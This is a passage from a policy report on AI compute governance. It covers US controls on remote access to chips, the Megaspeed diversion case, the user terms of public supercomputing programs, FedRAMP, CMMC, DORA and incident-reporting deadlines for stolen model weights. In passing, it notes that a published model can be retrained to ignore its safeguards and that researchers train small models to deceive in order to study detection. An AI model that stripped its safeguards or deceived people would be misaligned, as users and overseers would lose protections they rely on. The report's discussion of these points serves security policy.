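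The November rule takes a narrower view of security than the Diffusion Rule, which included outside assessments, guards and limits on data leaving a server. It also deleted the export classification for AI model weights that the Diffusion Rule had created. The bureau still lists cyber-espionage and "algorithmic theft" among the harms an adversary could commit with rented chips, but the rule addresses them by keeping the adversary from becoming a customer. An operator that checked its customers carefully but protected its servers badly could comply even while a foreign intelligence agency copied its American customers' models.

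The bureau could add security duties when it grants individual licenses. It did something similar in January 2026, when it published license terms in the Federal Register for selling certain chips to China. The buyer had to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers. A license for a data center in Malaysia, for example, could require an outside security review or notice of a breach within 72 hours. But such terms would not bind an American company that qualifies for the exemption, or any data center that needs no license.

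### The Megaspeed investigation

The rule appeared during a public controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. The company was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the case in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, Commerce agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials visited Megaspeed to check how it was using the equipment, and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice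 Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The departments did not disclose what the agents found during the visit or why Nvidia stopped selling. They promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which is not an accusation that any occurred. Commerce had paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by November 11, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

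Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

If Megaspeed bought 10,000 chips and the lawyers' census finds 10,000 with matching serial numbers, the chips are not in China. But the census would not show who had used them. A Chinese developer could have rented every machine remotely, and before November 2026 a rental to an independent customer may have been lawful. The investigation into diversion is therefore better evidence for licensing shipments to Singapore than for restricting remote access.

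Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List in a filing on November 23 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The companies now need a license for anything covered by the export regulations, and officials will refuse it by default. Officials cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. They did not say that diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*).

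That low standard of proof lets the government act before it can win a criminal case. Even so, the listing came 17 months after the site visit. Megaspeed kept growing in the meantime. A photograph taken on October 22 and published with *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) shows a large data center that the company was building in Kota Tinggi, Malaysia. Nvidia's refusal to sell had evidently not ended Megaspeed's plans, though the construction does not show that it had found another source of chips.

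Physical smuggling goes beyond this case. The two departments said prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Customer checks at a data center would do little to stop the smuggling of chips that never reach it.

### The dispute over earlier rentals

The bureau's treatment of existing services may produce the hardest legal arguments. A data center operator that was already renting above the threshold to Chinese companies when the rule appeared must obtain a license within 90 days (by February 17, 2027) to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". The rule's wording requires the license to be granted by then, so an operator that has applied could still miss the deadline if officials are slow. The comment period ends only four weeks before the deadline, which leaves the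 bureau little time to change the terms before they affect existing contracts.

The threat of future restrictions works best against an operator that wants to keep expanding. A company that already has all the chips it needs could keep renting them out until they become obsolete, although it would risk penalties if the bureau treated this as a violation and could reach its assets or American suppliers.

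Operators also face uncertainty about whether their conduct before November was legal. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau makes "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. The bureau calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, and notes that companies already needed a license to export advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in China. If "for" is read broadly, an independent operator that ordered chips specifically for a Chinese tenant might have needed a license even before the rule.

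The 2009 and 2014 positions gave operators good reason to believe that renting out computing power was outside the export regulations, and Wiley concludes that US controls did not bar these services before the new rule. This seems right for an ordinary cloud company that rented spare machines to a Chinese customer. The argument is weaker for an operator that bought an entire cluster to fill one Chinese company's order, because the old opinions dealt with computing services, not the purpose of a chip shipment. Such an operator has an awkward choice, since applying to continue the service would also give the government evidence about how it began.

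### Reactions in Washington and Southeast Asia

The bureau argues that the rule aligns the treatment of remote access with controls on physical shipments. The House's lopsided vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that many members of Congress agree that remote use should need a license. The Commerce Department also faced political pressure to act. Shortly before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the measure could help the department answer its critics.

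Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a ban on rentals would give up the control cloud providers have over their customers. The November rule partly meets this objection because it exempts small rentals and allows licenses for large ones. How fully it does so depends on how many licenses the bureau grants.

Some of the criticism concerned who wrote the rule. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen with one of the bureau's rules. The bureau's licensing officers must now use other officials' definitions to decide what counts as a linked data center or a recommender system.

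On November 16, a Singapore government spokesperson responded that the country does not condone companies using their association with it to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The government was also studying the rule and discussing the details with US authorities. Washington had threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion, so Singapore had reason to be concerned about more than its own data centers.

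Malaysia told its data centers to comply with the rule. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and analysts warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) also expected the rule to damage the region's reputation, though the article presented it as an opportunity to strengthen local regulation too. A government that checked data centers' customers itself would have a better case for being removed from the list of five.

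South-east Asia's data centers have drawn money from both American and Chinese technology companies, so a rule that separates the two groups of customers affects the basis of their business. More restrictions may follow. The day before the rule took effect, Wen (2026) reported in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that US lawmakers wanted to add several export-control measures to the annual defense bill.

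## Publicly funded computing and the terms of its use

A government that pays for a supercomputer can set conditions in the agreement that users accept before they log in. It can do this without an export rule or a lease of federal land like those planned under Biden's revoked order. Several public programs now give researchers and young companies free computing time under such agreements. Many of the agreements are public, unlike the terms for G42 and Humain. They contain sensible rules about passwords, sanctions and sharing results, but little about the security or dangers of the models that users train.

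### Where each program's terms come from

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot is a pool of computing time, models and data. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the Energy Department, companies and nonprofits contribute to it, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. The machines have many owners, so a user's security duties depend on which machine they are given. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) is the closest thing to a common set of rules. It covers a network of research computers that NSF supports, and the ACCESS help desk also handles NAIRR users' requests. Users of a company's machine may have different duties.

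The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) launched it on November 24, 2025, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) counted 297 projects in the first year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the order requires the department to write standard agreements for research, data use and model sharing, set uniform cybersecurity standards for outside collaborators, and vet those collaborators rigorously. The order specifies which subjects the department's terms must cover but not how strict the duties will be.

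The UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers time on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, describes the most open way to apply. Anyone who uses Isambard-AI also accepts the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, a contract they enter on behalf of their institution.

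In the EU, AI Factories are centers built around the supercomputers of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a public body. EuroHPC JU decides who gets time on the machines, and each host center adds its own terms. One of the machines is LUMI in Finland, whose user terms were revised in February (LUMI, 2026).

CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, does not appear to have user terms yet. A 2025 state law, SB 53, set up a consortium to design the cluster, with a plan due by January 1, 2027.

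| | NAIRR Pilot | Genesis Mission | UK AIRR (Isambard-AI) | EU AI Factories (LUMI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | US researchers and educators at universities, nonprofits and public bodies; startups and small firms with federal grants | Outside collaborators whom the Energy Department approves | UK-based researchers in academia, industry and other organizations | Researchers, public bodies and companies in the EU and associated countries |
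| Identity and security checks | Institutional email; under ACCESS rules, project leaders vet their teams | Rigorous vetting and uniform cybersecurity standards, which the department must define | Organizational email; login through an approved institution; due diligence | Organizational email; project leaders vet their teams and check sanctions lists |
| Disclosure | Public project summary, progress updates and final report; publication expected | Depends on the department's agreements | Project plan; costs and past subsidies for firms; results freely available | Progress on request; final report; results public unless otherwise agreed |
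| Deadline for reporting a compromised account | "Immediately" under ACCESS rules | Not set in the order | A duty to report, with no deadline | "Promptly" |
| Consequences of a breach | Possible loss of access to all ACCESS machines | Depends on the department's agreements | Suspension or termination; the institution may have to pay for losses | Suspension or termination without notice; liability for damage and costs |

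### Vague deadlines and conflicting terms

None of these documents gives users a deadline in hours. "Immediately" is probably enough for a stolen password, since one email lets the operator close the account. "Immediately" is less clear when a team needs several days to confirm a suspected breach, because the team cannot tell whether the duty begins when it suspects a breach or when it has proof. ACCESS partly avoids this problem by requiring users to report suspected breaches as well as known ones. AARC's *Acceptable Use Policy*, a template for research-computing centers, has a similar clause with the word "promptly", and shared templates may explain why the terms look so alike.

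The documents for Isambard-AI are harder to reconcile. The University of Bristol requires users to report a leaked password or any system compromise they become aware of, but the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* only "strongly encourages" them to report breaches of its security policies. Under the same policy, the center may ask for multifactor authentication, although a user's home institution might require it anyway. RAND lists that measure under SL1, its lowest security level.

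Startups face a larger conflict. UKRI (2025) offers small and medium-sized UK companies up to 20,000 hours on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual type of AI chip, to develop products before market launch. But the Isambard-AI contract prohibits "any commercial use" and research for private or commercial gain. A company's award letter may resolve this conflict. Logging in counts as accepting the contract, so a founder should first get written confirmation of whether the planned work is allowed.

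Rules about nationality and sanctions also differ. NLR's *Appropriate Use Policy*, from a US Energy Department laboratory, excludes citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, Sudan and North Korea wherever they live. The export restrictions annex for LUMI, in Finland, instead covers sanctions lists, affiliations and where people use the machine. It also forbids uses that would violate US export controls, because the American suppliers of LUMI's hardware and software put those controls into their contracts.

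### One project from application to final report

Biologists at a Portuguese university who want to train a protein-design model on LUMI would apply to EuroHPC JU, which checks whether they are eligible. Under its AI call (EuroHPC JU, 2024), the host then checked whether a project was technically feasible, and two independent experts scored its excellence, its innovation and impact, and its work plan. A project needed at least 3 out of 5 on each criterion and 10 points in total. No criterion mentioned security or misuse. An expert who feared that the model could help someone design a toxin might have given it a lower score for impact, but the criteria did not require experts to consider that risk.

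Startups can face even less scrutiny when they apply. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) states that new industrial users will receive a decision within two working days, after checks only on eligibility and technical fit.

Once the biologists have their award, the project leader is responsible for most of the identity checking. The leader must ensure that each member's identity has been vetted and that nobody is on a sanctions list. Members also confirm that they have no affiliation with organizations operating in sanctioned countries. Read literally, this clause could exclude a doctor who works part-time for an aid agency in one of those countries, so the team may need to ask LUMI what it means.

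During the project, the team can use the machine only for its approved purpose. If a thief gets a doctoral student's password in the fifth month and copies the model's weights, the student must promptly tell LUMI about the password, and LUMI can suspend the account. LUMI must also notify Finland's foreign ministry if it suspects a breach of export restrictions, and the police if it suspects a crime. But the terms do not separately require the team to report that the weights were copied. If the thief instead copies them from a laptop in Portugal, without touching any LUMI account, the duty to report a compromised account does not apply. Biden's terms for federal land would have extended security standards to weights developed at a site, which is a better way to protect a model that will be kept after its time on the machine ends.

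When the allocation ends, the team must write a final report. The 2024 call allowed three months for this, and a missed report could disqualify later applications from anyone in the research group. The biologists therefore had a firmer deadline and a clearer penalty for the final report than for reporting a stolen password. EuroHPC JU could publish the report a year after the allocation ended.

The 2024 NAIRR Pilot instructions asked project teams for short updates after one and three months and a three-page final report. The pilot also posted each project's summary and its leader's name online, so the public could learn what the computing was for before seeing any results.

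### Protection for the machines, but little for the models

Most of these duties protect the shared computer, the other people using it, or the public's investment, which is reasonable because one careless user can expose hundreds of others. A few clauses go further. The biologists would have promised EuroHPC JU not to use their results for military purposes. LUMI's users must report illegal research. ACCESS users may not let their accounts be used by automated processes they did not start, which would rule out another person's AI agent.

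The Isambard-AI contract has the strictest terms. Users must comply with the EU AI Act where it applies, with UK laws on AI and with government guidance. They must also answer reasonable questions about their data and results so that the university operating the machine can check compliance. The university can halt a program to protect its legitimate interests, and can end access if someone's use poses a security risk "to the System or any third party". That wording might apply to a dangerous model even if it does not harm the supercomputer. The university caps most of its own liability at £1,000, while the user's institution must cover third-party claims arising from its use of the machine. This gives the institution a financial reason to ask what its researchers are training.

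Even so, the contract does not require tests for dangerous capabilities, encrypted weights or a report when a finished model is stolen from somewhere else. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* includes AI safety research among Isambard-AI's official purposes, and NAIRR lists it as a focus area. Both programs help people study AI risks, but that does not require other users to assess the risks of their own models.

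The duty to share results can conflict with security. The Energy Department wants plans for protecting what happens on its leased land, whereas LUMI and NAIRR expect their users to publish. Openness is the right default for publicly funded science, and other researchers can find errors in published work, but a model that designs toxins is safer unpublished. LUMI allows exceptions by agreement, so a team that recognizes the problem in time could ask for one.

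### How dangerous a public allocation could be

The standard UK award is far too small to train a frontier model. UKRI gives each project up to 10,000 GPU hours. Isambard-AI's chips are about as fast as an H100, so at 40 percent of their theoretical maximum the award provides

10,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 operations.

In 2024, Commerce proposed requiring reports at 10^26 operations, about 7,000 times this amount. Even a team using all 5,448 of the machine's chips would need about 17 months to reach that threshold.

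Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In 2024 EuroHPC JU offered projects a fixed 32,000 node hours each on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. Each node (a server in the cluster) has four H100-generation chips, so on the same assumptions an award provided about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, enough for a single academic project to train a biological model above the order's threshold.

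Retraining is a concern as well as training from scratch. A team can use a small fraction of a UK award to retrain a published model to ignore its safeguards. A duty based only on the number of operations would not cover this, so applicants would also need to state on the form what their project changes and why.

### Whether to add safety duties

The funder is unusually well placed to impose such duties because it reads a description of the project before granting access, controls the machine, and can refuse further time to a team that breaks the rules. A private cloud provider may know only what a customer rents. Public programs could add a question about misuse to the application and require projects that raise concern to report stolen weights. For all other projects, this would add a few minutes to the application.

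Heavier duties would quickly cost more than the award is worth. On IFP's 2024 figures, an H100 costs about $1.35 an hour to own and power, so 10,000 hours cost the operator roughly $13,500. A commercial provider would charge more, but a single outside security review could still cost much of what the award is worth. A large university might absorb that cost, while a two-person startup might drop its application or rent a few chips elsewhere. Europe could also no longer decide on applications in two days if an expert had to examine every small project for misuse.

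Badly written rules could obstruct safety research too. To test ways of detecting deception, researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people. A ban on harmful models would stop this work, but a requirement to keep such models on restricted servers would let it continue.

The best compromise is to approve most projects after one or two extra questions and reserve expert review, restricted storage and prompt reporting of theft for the few that need them. Biological design tools trained with more than 10^23 operations would be an obvious place to start. Reviewers would need access to specialists, since a computer scientist who can judge a training plan may not recognize a dangerous protein.

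Genesis could justify stricter terms for more of its users. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the Energy Department must run the platform under classification rules and federal cybersecurity standards, with strong vetting of outsiders. The department may also have more leverage than a university computing center. If money moved from ordinary grants to Genesis, scientists would have fewer alternatives and would accept more demanding conditions, including some their work did not need. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reported that the mission's head, Darío Gil, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

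Britain has less reason for strict terms today, but it plans to expand AIRR's capacity at least twenty-fold by 2030. If the standard award grew in proportion, it would provide about 2.9 × 10^23 operations, nearly three times Executive Order 14110's threshold for biological models.

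## Security and incident terms set by government and bank customers

A cloud provider that wants a US agency or a European bank as a customer has to accept that customer's security terms. Such terms are older than AI-specific rules, which often copy them. For example, Biden's order on federal land and the Diffusion Rule both used FedRAMP's high-impact standards, so a gap in FedRAMP can become a gap in an AI rule.

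### How FedRAMP approves a cloud service

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which dates from 2011, lets federal agencies share one review of a cloud service. Before then, each agency vetted services separately and sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently, according to a March 2026 investigation by the news organization ProPublica.

Under the traditional process, a service has one of three impact levels, depending on whether a breach could do limited harm to an agency (low), serious harm (moderate), or severe or catastrophic harm (high). The provider must meet 156 security controls from NIST's catalog at the low level, 323 at the moderate level and 410 at the high level. The provider hires an outside assessor to test the controls, and FedRAMP reviews the results. Each agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, a decision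 called an authorization to operate.

FedRAMP now issues "certifications" because, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people thought FedRAMP approval meant the whole government had accepted the risk. The program has also replaced its impact levels with four classes, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D correspond to low, moderate and high.

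FedRAMP certifies a particular service rather than the company that provides it, so an AI developer can sell agencies a certified chatbot while training its next model on a cluster that no FedRAMP assessor has examined.

Approval also brings continuing duties. FedRAMP used to call these "continuous monitoring", but the phrase had come to mean little more than scanning for known flaws. Under the 2026 rules, a provider must report every quarter on its incidents (or attest that there were none), the weaknesses it has decided to accept, and the agencies that use the service directly. It must also give 30 business days' notice of any change that could introduce substantive security risks, and send further notices before and after the work. Routine changes need no notice. The provider classifies each change, so a company that replaces the AI model behind a federal service would be the first to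 judge how risky the replacement is.

### The 20x reform

In 2025, FedRAMP announced a faster process called 20x. Under the old process, a provider writes long descriptions of its security measures. Under 20x, it has to demonstrate results through "Key Security Indicators", using automated data where possible. For example, a provider might supply regular data from its login system to show that all administrators use multifactor authentication, instead of writing that they do.

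FedRAMP (2026) opened applications for Class A on August 3 and for Classes B and C on August 31. It planned to test Class D late in the year and offer it formally in early 2027. The program will stop accepting new applications under the old process on June 11, 2027, though existing certifications will last until at least the end of 2028.

AI companies were among the first to use the new process. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, earned the first Class C certification under the full 2026 rules (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). OpenAI's ChatGPT already had a Class C certification from the pilot phase, and Google's Gemini for Government had one at Class B. Nearly 100 products were starting the process, including some from Anthropic.

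Automated evidence can show that a security measure stopped working last week, whereas a written plan may describe a measure that never worked. But the reform also gives providers more discretion, so agencies will need to read the evidence more carefully than before. FedRAMP has removed most of the specific settings it used to prescribe within NIST's controls, and it now expects government-validated encryption only for sensitive data.

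The program has few people to check that evidence. ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while it approved services at a record pace. The General Services Administration, which houses the program, said FedRAMP's role was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. Many agencies also lack the staff to make that decision.

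### When a provider must tell its federal customers

FedRAMP's *Incident Communications Procedures* previously required providers to report any incident within one hour of identifying it. In its *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026), FedRAMP conceded that most providers were not properly following its procedures, so the short deadline evidently did little good by itself.

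Under the new rules in FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication*, a provider first evaluates whether an incident affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If so, it rates the likely effect on agencies from N1 (minimal) to N5 (debilitating for more than one agency). A provider that skips the rating must treat the incident as N5. For incidents rated N3 or above, the first report is due within 15 minutes for a Class D service, one hour for Class C and six hours for Class B. For Class A, six hours is recommended but not required.

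The 15-minute deadline is less strict than it looks because it starts only when the provider has finished its evaluation, which must be "prompt" but has no time limit. FedRAMP stated that a provider that regularly waits days before evaluating incidents would not violate the procedures, although its customers might reconsider using it. The old one-hour deadline started when the provider identified the incident.

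The provider must then send updates, as often as every three hours in the most serious cases, and a final report after recovery. The reports go to FedRAMP and every affected agency. Providers no longer have to notify the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cyber defense agency, because they often can't tell how much the stolen data matters. It may be copies of public documents or the names of informants. The affected agency now has to inform CISA, which should make the reports more useful but adds a step.

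A provider that neglects these duties must submit a plan to correct the problem and gets three months to do so before it risks losing its certification. The rules have been mandatory for new 20x applicants since July 4, 2026, and become mandatory for existing certifications on January 1, 2027, with some further grace periods.

FedRAMP's rules protect federal data but not the provider's own secrets, so an AI developer would not have to report it if a thief copied its model weights without touching agency data. An AI rule based on FedRAMP's standards therefore needs its own definition of an incident that covers such theft.

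### The Defense Department's 72-hour clause and CMMC

Defense contractors work under a separate clause in the Defense Department's procurement rules. A contractor must report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it if the incident affects covered defense information (mainly unclassified but sensitive technical and operational data), a system that holds such information, or the contractor's ability to provide operationally critical support. The definition of a cyber incident includes potential as well as actual harm. The contractor must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give the department access for forensic analysis on request. Subcontractors that handle the same information have the same duties.

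The clause also requires contractors to follow NIST's standard for controlled unclassified information, SP 800-171. For years the department relied largely on their word that they did. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the department began adding to contracts in November 2025, requires a check before the award:

- Level 1 covers basic contract information. The contractor assesses itself each year against 15 requirements.
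- Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and all 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Depending on the contract, the contractor assesses itself or hires an accredited outside firm every three years.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant for attacks by states. The Defense Department's own assessors do the checking.

Under FedRAMP, companies choose and pay their assessors. Level 3 avoids this weakness, but it uses scarce government staff, so the department can apply it only to a small share of contractors.

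The Justice Department uses the False Claims Act against contractors that misrepresent their security. The Act allows the government to recover up to three times its losses, so a contractor can lose more than the contract itself. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted the defense terms without complying with them. The Act lets the government punish a false promise even when it needs the contract to continue.

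Congress has told the Defense Department to extend these rules to AI. The 2026 defense policy act, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires. The framework expressly covers model weights, source code and training data, and applies to companies that develop, store or host the systems. Its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, which include classified military networks. The department must then write the framework into its procurement rules and CMMC, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

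The framework comes closer to protecting models than FedRAMP does, since it must cover theft of the AI system itself and include procedures for reporting incidents. But the act sets no date for finishing the framework and required only a status update to Congress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. The department must also weigh the security benefits against slower AI development, so a developer can argue against a strict rule on grounds that Congress has already accepted. A separate section tells the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by nation-states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

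### What European banks must demand from suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. It makes them responsible for the terms in their technology contracts, so a supplier that wants a European bank as a customer has to accept those terms, even though DORA mainly regulates the bank.

Every contract must state where the supplier will process and store data, and ensure that the bank can recover its data if the supplier goes bankrupt. The supplier must also help during an incident that involves its service, either at no extra cost or at a price agreed in advance, so that it cannot negotiate a fee while the bank's systems are down.

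The terms are stricter when the service supports a "critical or important function", such as payments. The bank, its auditors and its regulators must have the right to inspect the supplier and obtain documents. The supplier must test its contingency plans, take part in the bank's security tests when required and warn the bank of developments that could seriously affect the service. The contract must also include exit terms, with a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere.

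It is harder to plan an exit from an AI model than from ordinary storage. Suppose a bank uses a language model to look for fraud in payments. The bank can copy its records to another provider in days, but another model will flag different payments and may need months of testing. If the developer plans to retire the model on short notice, the clause that sets a transition period is probably the most valuable one in the contract.

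Audit rights are less useful to a small bank, which would learn little by sending two auditors to an Amazon data center. DORA's detailed rules allow banks to share an audit or use a supplier's certificates, but they can't rely on certificates alone indefinitely for critical functions.

DORA also lets EU supervisors directly oversee suppliers that much of the financial system depends on. In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named 19 such critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, so European supervisors could inspect the companies that rent computing power to these developers but had no equivalent power over the developers.

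A supervisor can demand information, inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, it can face a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a supplier with annual turnover of $100 billion, that is

$100 billion ÷ 365 × 0.01 ≈ $2.7 million a day,

or about $500 million over six months. The penalty does not apply to a supplier that cooperates fully and then ignores a recommendation. In that case, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their contracts as a last resort. They would hesitate to do so if thousands of banks had no quick replacement, which is why the exit plans matter to supervisors as well as to each bank.

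### Reporting deadlines compared

DORA requires the bank, not the supplier, to report a major incident to the bank's financial regulator. The bank must send the first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of discovering it. It can meet that deadline only if its cloud provider tells it about the incident quickly, so its contract with the provider needs to set a shorter deadline.

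The EU's NIS2 directive extended cybersecurity duties to 18 critical sectors (Atlantic Council, 2026). Cloud providers and data centers are covered and must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. For cloud providers, EU rules count an incident as significant if, for example, it takes the whole service offline for more than 30 minutes or could let someone extract the provider's trade secrets.

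The United States has no equivalent in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but these duties depend on a final rule. CISA postponed that rule to May 2026 and then expected to finish it in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule was still unfinished on September 4, when *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) described the continuing discussions.

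AI laws add duties for developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require reports of "critical safety incidents". The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

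| Scheme | What triggers a report | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Likely harm to the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data | 15 minutes to one business day after evaluation | FedRAMP and affected agencies |
| Defense Department clause | Cyber incident affecting covered defense information, systems that hold it or critical support | 72 hours after discovery | Defense Department |
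| DORA | Major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of discovery | The firm's financial regulator |
| NIS2 | Significant incident at a company in a covered sector | 24 hours after discovery | National incident-response team or regulator |
| US critical-infrastructure act (rule not final in September 2026) | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | CISA |
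| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if danger is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI code of practice | Serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

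What triggers a reporting duty matters more than the deadline. Suppose an American developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of a model it sells worldwide, but no customer data was taken and nobody has been hurt. The developer would not have to report the theft under FedRAMP, and would have to report it under the defense clause only if the affected system held defense information. California's SB 53 covers the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition that included thefts that increased the risk of critical harm, but the amended act largely follows California's.

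A developer that signed the EU code would have five days to report the same theft, because the code lists the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. If the developer counts as a cloud provider under NIS2, it might have only 24 hours, since model weights are probably trade secrets. European officials could therefore learn about a theft in California within a week, even though none of the US schemes in the table required the developer to report it.

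California's injury trigger makes sense for a law about catastrophic harm, but it would work poorly as an access condition meant to protect model weights. A government that learns of a theft early can warn other developers and look for the thief, but by the time someone has been injured, the weights may have spread too widely to recover.

Signatories to the code also agree that they need to track relevant information before an incident occurs, because the records needed to reconstruct it may otherwise be lost or overwritten. The 2023 theft of American officials' email shows how much can depend on such records.

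### The 2023 theft of officials' email

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the Microsoft email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The most detailed account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and private experts.

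The hackers had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, which prove to an email server that a user has already logged in. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed the change. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a second flaw it also worked for organizations, so the hackers could forge a token for almost any Exchange Online account. Microsoft developed 46 hypotheses about what had happened, but nine months later it still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

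The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. Its security staff noticed anomalies on June 15, and the next day they received alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule analyzed MailItemsAccessed, a log that records when someone opens items in a mailbox. State could read that log only because it paid for Microsoft's premium G5 license. A customer with a cheaper license might have had no way to detect the same intrusion.

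ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had approved the Microsoft government cloud that the hackers entered. That approval did not stop Microsoft from leaving an old key in use or charging extra for the log that exposed the theft. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, which a customer could not tell from a pass-or-fail certificate.

A faster reporting deadline would have changed little, because the hackers had access to some mailboxes for about 1,000 hours before anyone noticed, and every deadline in the table starts after discovery. Logs that customers can read would have helped more. Similarly, AI developers that rent computing power may need the cloud provider's records to discover that someone has copied their model weights.

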